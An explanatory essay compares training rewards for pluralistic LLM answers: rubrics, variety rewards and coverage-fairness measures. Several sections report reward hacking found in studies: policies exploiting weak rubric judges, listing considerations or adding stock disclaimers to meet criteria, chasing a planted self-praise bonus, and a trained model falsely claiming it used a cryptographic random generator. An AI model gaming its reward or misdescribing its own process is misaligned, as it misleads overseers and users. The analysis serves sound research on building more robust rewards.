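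These scores can't be compared with the 0.35 to 0.41 from human raters, because the new prompt makes it easier for a list to do well. For example, a ten-sentence answer on the drinking age might give one clear sentence to each of the six perspectives and four to other matters. A participant who cares about brain development might rate it 2 or 3, since nine of the sentences are about something else. Under the new prompt, the judge is not supposed to lower the score merely because an answer includes several perspectives, and a clear match is enough for a 4. If the judge finds a clear match for every group, the answer counts as covering all six perspectives. The two-sided answer, which explains two perspectives properly, would probably still count as covering only two. Human raters can feel less well represented when their view is one of many, which lowers the scores of long lists, and the new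 instructions largely remove that effect.

They don't remove it completely. The judge should give only a 3, which is below the threshold, if the matching perspective is "diluted, buried, or not central". How well this works depends on how the judge interprets those words, and Fu and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's new ratings and human ones.

The earlier validation doesn't establish that these scores are accurate. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the rank correlation of 0.88 on only the 15 political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a prompt that included each participant's ratings of other answers. Fu and colleagues used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, without those ratings, on all 60 questions. Even the original judge gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.329 where people had given it 0.226, an error larger than Qwen3-8B's whole gain of 0.091. Scoring the same answers with both prompts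 would show how much of that gain depends on the new instructions, but Fu and colleagues report only the scores from their own prompt.

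## Rubrics: a reward for meeting a checklist of considerations

A developer can give a judge model a rubric instead of comparing embeddings. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for one question. For a question about the drinking age, one criterion might be "Explains that a lower limit could increase road deaths", with a weight of 3. The judge model reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet, and software turns the marks into a score. A rubric can also list faults with negative weights, so that the score penalizes them as well as omissions.

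### From marks to a reward

The usual reward is

r = (sum of the weights of all met criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

An answer that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault scores 1. Each fault subtracts its weight from the numerator.

OpenAI used an early form of this method for safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote rules about good and bad behaviour, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and had a language model grade answers against them. Their method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

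*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the idea to open-ended questions in fields such as medicine. For each question, a language model writes a separate rubric from the question and a reference answer, and labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The instructions for writing these rubrics suggest a conciseness criterion only "if brevity is valued" and class it as Optional, while completeness counts as Important.

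### Naming eight considerations or explaining four

Suppose a rubric on the drinking age has eight criteria. Road deaths, brain development, adulthood and supervised drinking have a weight of 3 each. States' rights, a separate limit for spirits, the burden on police and the example of other countries have a weight of 1 each. The positive weights add up to 16.

Suppose one answer explains the four heavily weighted considerations and omits the other four, while another mentions all eight in one line each ("Brain development is also a factor"). If the criteria require only a mention, the first answer scores 12/16 and the second 16/16. In a GRPO group of these two answers, the first gets an advantage of −1 and the second +1.

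The developer could add a fault, "Lists considerations without explaining them", with a weight of −4. The list then scores (16 − 4)/16, or 12/16, the same as the explanation. Both advantages become zero, so training favours neither answer. The penalty reverses the ranking only if it exceeds the total weight of everything the explanation leaves out, which differs from question to question.

Changing the criteria from "mentions" to "explains why" has a much larger effect. The third answer in the table explains the four heavy considerations and names the four light ones. The table assumes that the judge marks correctly and applies the penalty only to answers that explain nothing.

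| Criteria | Explains four | Names eight | Explains four, names four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All require a mention | 12/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 |
| All require a mention, with a penalty of 4 for bare listing | 12/16 | 12/16 | 16/16 |
| All require an explanation | 12/16 | 0/16 | 12/16 |
| Heavy ones require an explanation, light ones a mention | 12/16 | 4/16 | 16/16 |

The last version is attractive because it includes minor considerations without requiring a paragraph on each. But whoever sets the weights decides which views an answer must give reasons for and which it only has to name. If the lightly weighted criteria are the views of a small minority, an answer can earn full marks while representing that minority badly.

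### MoReBench

The best-known rubrics for contested questions come from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. It has 1,000 dilemmas, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and another 24% concern weighing and integrating them.

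The experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever option those answers favoured. The developers tested this on 30 dilemmas by having experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one side. But they do often reward taking a side, unlike a reward for Overton pluralism. The one complete rubric the developers print gives 3 points for stating a clear conclusion.

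In that rubric's scenario, a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness on a Himalayan expedition, and the team must choose between turning back and completing its research. Some criteria require reasoning, such as recognizing that symptoms in the strongest climber could signal danger for everyone else. Others only require the answer to restate facts from the scenario, namely that turning back would jeopardize grant funding and reputations, that Alex is the most reliable climber, and that Alex's friend Maya wants to continue. Criteria for restating these facts and summarizing the dilemma account for 12 of the rubric's 45 positive points.

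*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in rubrics for research planning. In existing datasets, 11.9% to 34.1% of criteria could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could raise its reward by paraphrasing the question.

Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its responses in characters. A model that averages 60 points with 2,000 characters drops to 30. On raw scores for the models' reasoning before the final answer, a smaller model beat the largest one in all five model families with several sizes, but after the correction the largest came first in four of the five.

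This correction would work badly as a reward for individual answers. Suppose the explanation of four considerations takes 1,200 characters and the list of eight takes 400. With the penalty for bare listing, both have a raw score of 0.75. After the correction, the explanation scores 0.625 and the list scores 1.875.

### Training a model on MoReBench

*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used these rubrics as a training reward to test whether moral reasoning, where several answers can be defensible, needs an algorithm that preserves variety. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what appears to be an earlier version of the same study.

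Their reward treats faults more severely than the usual formula:

r = (met positive weight / total positive weight) − (met negative weight / total negative weight)

The expedition rubric gives a weight of −3 to claiming that one option is universally correct, and another −3 to recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya. Under the usual formula, either fault lowers the score by 3/45, or 0.07. Under this one, it lowers the score by 3/6, or 0.5, which is half the credit available from all the positive criteria. In the drinking-age example, if bare listing were the only fault in the rubric, the list's score would fall from 1 to 0 and the explanation's would stay at 0.75. This formula could therefore strongly discourage listing, but only if the experts had written a criterion against it. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmark's criteria have a negative weight.

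Using GPT-5 as the judge throughout training would have been too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used it to label sample answers and trained a much smaller judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87.1% of judgments for the ordinary dilemmas, but only 69.2% for a companion set where a model must reason within a named moral theory.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with five algorithms. Four of these, PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO, maximise the reward. The fifth, FlowRL, trains the policy to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward and a larger β favours high scores more strongly. If two answers earn the same top score, FlowRL's target distribution makes them equally likely, whereas a reward-maximising policy can do just as well by always writing one of them.

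| Method | Qwen, dilemmas | Llama, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO beat FlowRL in every column, which supports the finding that reward-maximising training can match or outperform distribution matching. But FlowRL also beat PPO and GRPO in every column. The gaps among the reward-maximising methods are larger than the gap between DAPO and FlowRL, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter more than whether it preserves variety. The comparison includes only one distribution-matching method, so it is weak evidence about the approach as a whole.

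Zhang and colleagues also examined how varied high-reward answers were by computing embeddings of 500 such answers to each question and plotting them in two dimensions. In the six comparisons they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas gathered around one. The plots are only suggestive, because projecting embeddings onto two dimensions can distort the distances between them.

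The sample answers show the pattern more clearly. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. Six answers, from models trained with three of the algorithms, all describe the situation, give the pros and cons of two options, and then recommend writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately with the brand.

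This finding concerns variety across samples, not coverage within one answer. Similar answers are not in themselves a problem for Overton pluralism, because a policy that always presents the full range of views will tend to repeat itself.

The rubrics also make some concentration likely. A mathematics reward checks only the final result, so every valid route to it earns full marks. A rubric with 18 positive criteria gives full marks only to answers that meet all 18, so those answers will share a lot of content. The concentration may therefore come from the checklist as much as from anything about morality. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL* reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that whether a task needs an algorithm that preserves variety depends on the reward, and that researchers should test whether it does.

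The experiment doesn't show that training improved coverage, because it did not measure coverage of the perspectives people hold. Zhang and colleagues observe that the blogger answers mention several stakeholders but reduce the dispute to trust versus benefit, without developing the different values people might bring to it. The reward also does not correct for length. The small judge was also part of the evaluation, so some of the gains could come from exploiting its mistakes.

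### What happens when another judge checks the marks

The most detailed evidence of such exploitation comes from medicine and science rather than contested questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on rubrics in both fields. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

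Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Field | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training was not real by the panel's standards. The true rates of wrongly credited criteria may be higher than those measured, since a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if the whole panel rejected it. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

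These results are a reason for caution about the MoReBench experiment. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% in both fields. The small moral judge's rate of agreement with GPT-5 is between those two models' rates for ordinary dilemmas and below both for moral theories. The comparison is rough because agreement with GPT-5 is a different measure from agreement with a panel.

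Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 33% of cases, the criterion had several required parts and the answer met only some of them. In 21%, the answer was merely on the right topic. In 17%, it made the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualification.

All three mistakes would weaken an "explains why" criterion. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a bare label as an explanation 20% of the time. Adding four labels to the answer that explains four considerations then raises its expected reward by 4 × 0.2/16, or 0.05, with no penalty. As with the uniqueness term in OP-GRPO, a difference this small can be decisive when the answers in a group otherwise tie.

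Splitting a criterion into parts doesn't necessarily help. *MoReBench* requires each criterion to test a single aspect, which makes a judge less likely to overlook a missing part. But if "Names brain development and explains why it matters" becomes two criteria, a response can earn the points for the first just by mentioning brain development. A single criterion such as "Explains why alcohol is a particular risk to a developing brain" avoids both problems.

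### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A stronger judge doesn't make up for a checklist that omits important faults. For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

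On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. Its answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% concerned correctness or the absence of something undesirable. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while they met a slightly smaller share of the correctness and absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation. Retraining with a different balance of criteria would better test the cause.

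*MoReBench* has a similar balance, with negative criteria making up about a tenth of the total weight. Its instructions to experts suggest a weight of −1 for tangents and poor style, but fewer than 1% of the criteria have that weight. A model trained on such rubrics has a much stronger incentive to add considerations than to leave any out.

A policy can also meet some presence criteria with stock phrases. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical criterion for advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can meet by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. A criterion for acknowledging disagreement on a contested question would have the same weakness as a reward based on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives.

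These comparisons still depend on language models as judges, and the panel may share mistakes with the training judges. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) added a human check in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. Training raised their model's automated accuracy from 36.2% to 50.2%, and an independent clinician rated 61% of responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. Rubric training can therefore produce answers that an expert finds usable, and the automated grading was stricter than the clinician's. But one person's ratings of acceptability don't show how much the training improved the answers.

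### Planting a known bias

A judge can also have preferences unrelated to the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding a known bias to the reward. An answer got its normal rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers could then track the two scores separately.

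They trained Qwen3-4B in eight combinations of bias and task, covering instruction following and health. In six of them, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The experiment shows that a biased judge can have this effect, but because the bonus was artificial, it doesn't show how often real judges have biases this strong.

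The policy began exploiting the bonus anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and it tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. Good answers to contested questions also often name several considerations, so if the same pattern holds there, a policy would learn early to merely list them.

### Criteria against known tricks

Once developers have seen a model exploit a rubric, they can add criteria that penalize the exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Zenan Huang, Yihong Zhuang and colleagues examined answers with unusually high rewards, then added a rubric for later training that penalizes opening flattery of the user and self-praise. The main risks for a coverage reward are different, but the same procedure could also work against bare lists and stock acknowledgements of disagreement. Such criteria cover only the tricks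 that developers have noticed, and the penalty must outweigh the points that the trick earns.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. That might stop a policy from fitting its answers to a particular set of criteria, but it wouldn't help with the eight-criterion example. If the criteria require only a mention, the list meets all of them, so it doesn't matter which ones are left out. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes the broader criticism that methods like this don't repair defects in the rubric itself, and proposes fixing them before training starts. For the drinking-age rubric, that would mean replacing "mentions" with "explains why."

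## MultiRole-R1 and Darling: a reward for variety

Reference lists and rubrics require someone to decide in advance what a good answer contains. A reward for variety avoids this by scoring how varied the output is. Two projects from 2025 built such rewards: MultiRole-R1, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Darling (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), from Meta.

Variety within one answer differs from variety across answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) labels an answer's stance as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". A model that tells half its users "yes" and the rest "no" varies across answers, but each user sees only one side. Overton pluralism requires variety within each answer, as when every answer is labeled "both". MultiRole-R1's diversity reward applies to a single answer but measures wording, while Darling's measures meaning but compares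 separate answers.

### MultiRole-R1: several roles in one chain of reasoning

In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason from several people's viewpoints before answering multiple-choice questions. The training questions came from GlobalOpinionQA (international survey questions), ETHICS (moral judgments) and BBQ (the social bias test that Huang and colleagues also used).

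The model first proposes roles that are likely to disagree. On the drinking age, these might be a trauma surgeon, a 19-year-old soldier and a bar owner. The model samples several chains of reasoning for each role, and the software keeps one that reaches the role's most common answer. It then joins the chains for three roles into one text, in random order. (In a pilot, roles beyond the third added few new opinions.) Supervised fine-tuning on 2,700 of these texts teaches the policy to reason in this format. GRPO then trains it on the reward

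R = δ · R_acc + (1 − δ) · R_div

R_acc rewards accuracy. On the survey questions, where the roles are countries, it is the share of roles that choose their country's most common answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, 54% of French respondents chose option A and 35% chose C, so a French role that argued for C would count as wrong. Each ETHICS and BBQ question has a single correct answer shared by all roles, and the roles' majority answer has to match it. R_acc therefore needs reference answers.

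R_div needs none. It is the average of eight measures:

| Measure | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | More distinct words relative to all words |
| Token entropy | Using words about equally often |
| Yule's K (inverted) | Less repetition of the same words |
| Distinct word sequences | Fewer repeated phrases |
| Adjacent sentences | Fewer words shared by neighbouring sentences |
| Sentence length | A mix of long and short sentences |
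| Sentence pattern | A mix of statements, questions and other types |
| Function words | An even mix of words such as "the" and "of" |

All eight measure wording rather than viewpoint. Wang and colleagues tried comparing embeddings of the roles' opinions but dropped the idea because the result depended too much on word choice. Differences in viewpoint come from fine-tuning and, on survey questions, from the accuracy reward.

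In a pilot, the best setting was 0.1, which is apparently the weight on diversity. Even a small weight can matter a great deal, because the diversity reward determines the advantages when answers tie on the main reward, as OP-GRPO's uniqueness term does. Wang and colleagues consider this a benefit, since it keeps training going when every answer in a group is correct. But once the policy reliably answers a question correctly, only the style of its answers affects the reward.

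### What the diversity term added

The experiments covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and six datasets, three of which the models had not trained on. Averaged over all 24 combinations, fine-tuning on the multi-role texts raised accuracy by 7.8 points over ordinary prompting. GRPO with the accuracy reward alone added 2.1 points, and including the diversity reward added another 1.0. Wang and colleagues credit 3.1 points to GRPO with the diversity reward, but about two thirds of that gain came without the diversity reward. Adding it lowered accuracy in only two of the 24 comparisons, both on the smallest model.

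They also counted the distinct options that the roles chose within one response:

| Training | GlobalOpinionQA | ETHICS | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.91 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| With GRPO for accuracy | 1.73 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| With GRPO for accuracy and diversity | 2.07 | 1.41 | 1.44 |

The survey column is the best evidence that rewarding varied wording can also increase the variety of opinions. Training for accuracy alone reduced the number of options, and adding the diversity reward more than reversed the drop. The other two columns barely change, and an increase there isn't clearly desirable, because a second option means at least one role was wrong. The count also leaves out reasons. If the surgeon chose 21 because of road deaths and the bar owner chose it because he fears losing his licence, they would count as one opinion.

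The policy does not seem to have increased its reward by writing longer answers. Responses averaged 1,573 words after fine-tuning, 850 after GRPO for accuracy and 658 after GRPO with the diversity reward. This is somewhat surprising, because the published diversity scores include a length adjustment that favours long answers. On ETHICS, the adjustment lowered the score for one model's 45-word answers from 49 to 36 and raised the score for its 1,288-word answers from 72 to 82. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether the training reward included this adjustment.

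### Darling: grouping answers by meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, addressed the tendency of trained models to give nearly the same answer every time. Their policy writes eight answers to each prompt. A classifier judges which of them mean the same thing, and the software puts those in one group. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group, which *Creative Priming* (2026) writes as

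D_i = (G − size of answer i's group) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of answers. Suppose the policy writes four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the others resemble nothing else in the set. The two "bug" jokes each score 2/3 and the others score 1. Multiplying this number by a quality score from a reward model gives the final reward.

The classifier was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent or different for NoveltyBench, a benchmark of variety. On 100 other pairs, it matched the human label 78% of the time, more often than GPT-4o or o1-mini.

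The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length, and how many distinct answers the model gave on NoveltyBench. The maximum is 10 because the benchmark takes ten answers to each prompt (*Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, 2025).

| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO for quality | 48.7% | 2.08 |
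| | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO for quality | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Training the smaller model for quality alone removed more than half of its variety. Darling restored that variety and improved quality further. Darling multiplies the quality and variety scores, but adding them also worked, giving a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers.

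The variety scores should be read with some caution, because Darling's classifier and the benchmark's were trained on the same human labels and may make the same mistakes. This is less of a problem for the results in competition mathematics, where the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct was higher than with ordinary GRPO, by 7.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 10.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. More variety doesn't always help, though. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found that several other methods made a model's output more random without a matching gain in reasoning.

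### Ten one-sided answers

Li and colleagues did not test Darling on contested questions, where its formula could penalize balanced answers. Suppose a policy writes ten answers on the drinking age, each making a different argument for the same side. Each answer is alone in its group, so it has a diversity of 1 and keeps its full quality score. If the policy instead writes ten excellent overviews of all six perspectives, the classifier may put them in one group, which would give each a diversity of 0 and a reward of 0.

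Suppose nine of ten answers are overviews with a quality of 0.9, and the tenth is a one-sided answer with a quality of 0.5. Each overview has a diversity of 1/9 and gets a reward of 0.1, while the one-sided answer has a diversity of 1 and gets a reward of 0.5. Darling subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.04 for each overview and +0.36 for the one-sided answer. Training would therefore make the one-sided answer more likely, even though it has the lowest quality.

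This may be acceptable for brainstorming, where a user can ask for many suggestions, but someone who asks once about the drinking age would get only one side of the debate, more or less at random.

The published samples also show that some of the varied reasons a model gives are not real. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the untrained Llama 3.3 70B named Amazon all four times. After training, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time. Such variety would be valuable on a contested question, since a perspective includes its reason. But when asked to pick a number, the trained model claimed in three of four answers to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it had one. Two of those three answers still gave 53, the number the untrained model had picked every time.

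### Three rewordings against three arguments

A small example shows what each kind of measure rewards. These sentences make one argument three times:

- "Young drivers crash more after drinking."
- "Alcohol makes teenage motorists likelier to have accidents."
- "Booze behind the wheel kills inexperienced adolescents."

These make three arguments in similar words:

- "The limit should stay at 21 because alcohol causes road deaths."
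- "The limit should stay at 21 because alcohol harms young brains."
- "The limit should fall to 18 because 18-year-olds can vote."

A third set has nothing to do with the question: "Bananas contain potassium. The train left at noon. Copper conducts electricity."

The table shows how each set scores on two of MultiRole-R1's measures when its sentences are treated as one text. It also shows the results of Darling's formula when the sentences are treated as three answers, assuming the classifier makes no mistakes.

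| Set | Distinct words / all words | Difference between neighbouring sentences | Groups by meaning | Darling's diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewordings | 21/21 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Three arguments | 20/32 = 0.63 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 11/11 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |

The vocabulary measures rank the three real arguments last. Grouping by meaning identifies the rewordings but gives the irrelevant sentences the same score as the arguments. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reached similar conclusions with larger sets of sentences. It found measures of content more reliable than measures of wording, though random sentences can score as diverse on both.

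The classifier is 78% accurate, so if its errors were independent, it would judge all three pairs of rewordings correctly only about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues took their labelled pairs from creative prompts, so the classifier's accuracy on political arguments could be lower.

A wording measure can also be much easier to exploit. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the policy often earned the mathematics reward by switching languages or adding reflections after the solution. In one sample, it solved a geometry problem and then added comments about what it had learned and how hard the question was. Most measures of wording would count such reflections as new, though they don't help solve the problem.

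### Doing without a list

The argument for variety rewards is that nobody has to anticipate every view. OP-GRPO gives no coverage credit for a sound argument that is missing from GPT-4's list, whereas a variety reward can credit that argument if it differs from the others. Developers can also apply a variety reward to any prompt without first writing thousands of lists of views.

Someone still has to decide what counts as different. *NoveltyBench* (2025) credits one co-author with annotating the data for its classifier, so what Darling counts as a new answer may depend heavily on that person's judgment. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that rewarding another measure of difference, the distance between embeddings, increased that distance but substantially reduced variety in tone and style.

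The main objection is that a diversity reward can credit views that almost nobody holds. For example, an answer proposing that the drinking age should depend on height would form a new group and earn the full diversity score. Darling's quality score should filter out nonsense, but a well-written case for a height limit might pass, because the reward model has no information about how many people hold a view.

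Other researchers restrict which answers can earn the bonus. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), an answer gets credit for diversity only if its quality exceeds a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards variety only among correct answers. In its experiments, rewarding variety in all answers made responses extremely long and sharply reduced test performance. Contested questions have no correct answer, so this filter can't be applied to them.

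Labels also need checking. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) describes how a policy could earn a diversity bonus just by renaming its problem-solving strategy, and prevents this by comparing the name with the content. MultiRole-R1 could use a similar check, since two roles, such as a surgeon and a police officer, may make the same argument about road deaths.

Fu and colleagues' uniqueness term compares the meaning of entries within one answer, which neither MultiRole-R1 nor Darling does, but like them it doesn't penalize irrelevant entries. A relevance test could exclude the bananas, but excluding the height limit requires evidence about what people believe, which a good reference list would contain.

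## Rewards that compare how well each group is represented

Training can compare how well a text serves different groups and reward fairness directly, however many views the text contains. Evidence about what each group believes can come from documents its members have written or from the people themselves. Anthropic's Paired Prompts compares answers to two opposite requests. Summarisation researchers and a team at Google DeepMind have compared how well a single text serves each group.

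### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

A program that summarizes hundreds of product reviews or political posts can easily underrepresent one group. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) argued that this can severely suppress the group's opinion, because posts included in a summary get far more exposure than the rest. The usual test of fairness was Proportional Representation, under which a group that wrote 67% of the reviews should supply 67% of the summary.

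Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Darling, objected in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that this test ignores repetition. In their example, 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the 33% that are negative are spread evenly over four topics. A summary that matches these proportions repeats one of the positive topics, and a better summary without the repetition counts as less fair under the test.

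Their alternative, Equal Coverage, measures how much of the summary each document supports. A language model first splits the summary into simple sentences that each state one fact. An entailment model then estimates the probability that a given document implies a given sentence. A document's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all the sentences. If p_k is the average coverage of group k's documents and p is the average for all documents, then

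Equal Coverage = average over the groups of |p_k − p|

and a perfectly fair summary scores 0.

Suppose a ten-sentence summary condenses six comments on the drinking age, of which four favor 21 and two favor 18. Each comment favoring 21 supports five sentences and each comment favoring 18 supports two, so the group averages are 0.5 and 0.2. The overall average is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2)/6, or 0.4. The groups differ from it by 0.1 and 0.2, and the average of these differences is the Equal Coverage value, 0.15.

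Coverage Parity measures whether many summaries tilt consistently towards the same group. It averages each group's signed differences over the whole collection before dropping the signs. Suppose a second summary, of six other comments with the same split, has group averages of 0.3 for 21 and 0.6 for 18. Its Equal Coverage value is also 0.15, but it leans towards 18 instead of 21. Across the two summaries, the differences are +0.1 and −0.1 for 21, and −0.2 and +0.2 for 18. Each group's differences average to 0, so Coverage Parity is 0. If both summaries had leaned towards 21 as the first one did, it would be 0.15.

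Li and colleagues checked Equal Coverage against human judgment using 25 summaries on which it disagreed with Proportional Representation. Annotators agreed with Equal Coverage on 17 of them. The researchers then tested 13 language models and found that most consistently favoured certain groups. Summaries of product reviews usually favoured negative reviews, summaries of tweets favoured left-leaning ones, and summaries of news articles mostly favoured right-leaning ones.

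A summary can also do well on Equal Coverage by representing every group equally badly. It would get a perfect score of 0 if every comment implied all of its sentences, as with "People have opinions about the drinking age", or if no comment implied any of them, as with sentences about gardening. Adding ten sentences about gardening to the first summary above would halve every coverage figure and cut its score from 0.15 to 0.075. The study's results suggest the same weakness, since sentences picked at random from the documents scored at least as fair as all 13 models on all five datasets.

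### FairPO: training on fairer and less fair summaries

In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) turned the measure into a training signal called FairPO (Fair Preference Optimization). FairPO builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model.

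The pairs come from summaries of slightly different inputs. Suppose a set has 20 posts and the model's summary leans towards a drinking age of 21. The software removes two posts (10%) from the overrepresented camp, and the model summarises the remaining 18. The software then restores them, removes two posts from the underrepresented camp, and gets a third summary. Of the three summaries, the one with the lowest Equal Coverage value is chosen and the one with the highest is rejected. Removing posts from opposite camps should make the pair differ more in fairness than a pair picked from three summaries of the same input.

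FairPO also gives the two summaries separate weights, which depend on how the model has treated each group in recent training steps. For the chosen summary, the weight for one group is

w = 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ))

O and U estimate how strongly recent summaries have overrepresented and underrepresented the group. C is positive if this summary overrepresents the group and negative if it underrepresents it, and τ controls how sharply the weight responds. Suppose recent summaries have underrepresented the camp for 18, so that O is 1 and U is 2. A chosen summary then gets a weight of 1.33 if it overrepresents this camp (C/τ = +1) and 0.67 if it underrepresents it (C/τ = −1). The ratio is inverted for rejected summaries, so training most strongly discourages those that add to the existing imbalance. The final weight is the average over the groups.

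The researchers trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on product reviews, tweets grouped by political ideology, and tweets for or against a target such as Hillary Clinton. The table shows averages over the three datasets. Lower values are fairer, and the numbers appear to be 100 times those of the earlier study.

| Model | Equal Coverage: untrained | DPO | FairPO | Coverage Parity: untrained | DPO | FairPO |
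|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14 | 4.72 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Mistral | 5.12 | 4.39 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11 | 4.46 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduced the consistent tilt by 62% to 73% but the unfairness of individual summaries by only 12% to 21%. The reduction for individual summaries matters more to someone who reads only one. The weights account for much of the reduction in consistent tilt. On one split of the data, training without them raised Coverage Parity by more than half for every model. The perturbed inputs helped less reliably. They lowered Equal Coverage for all three models, but Gemma's Coverage Parity was better without them (0.31 against 0.46).

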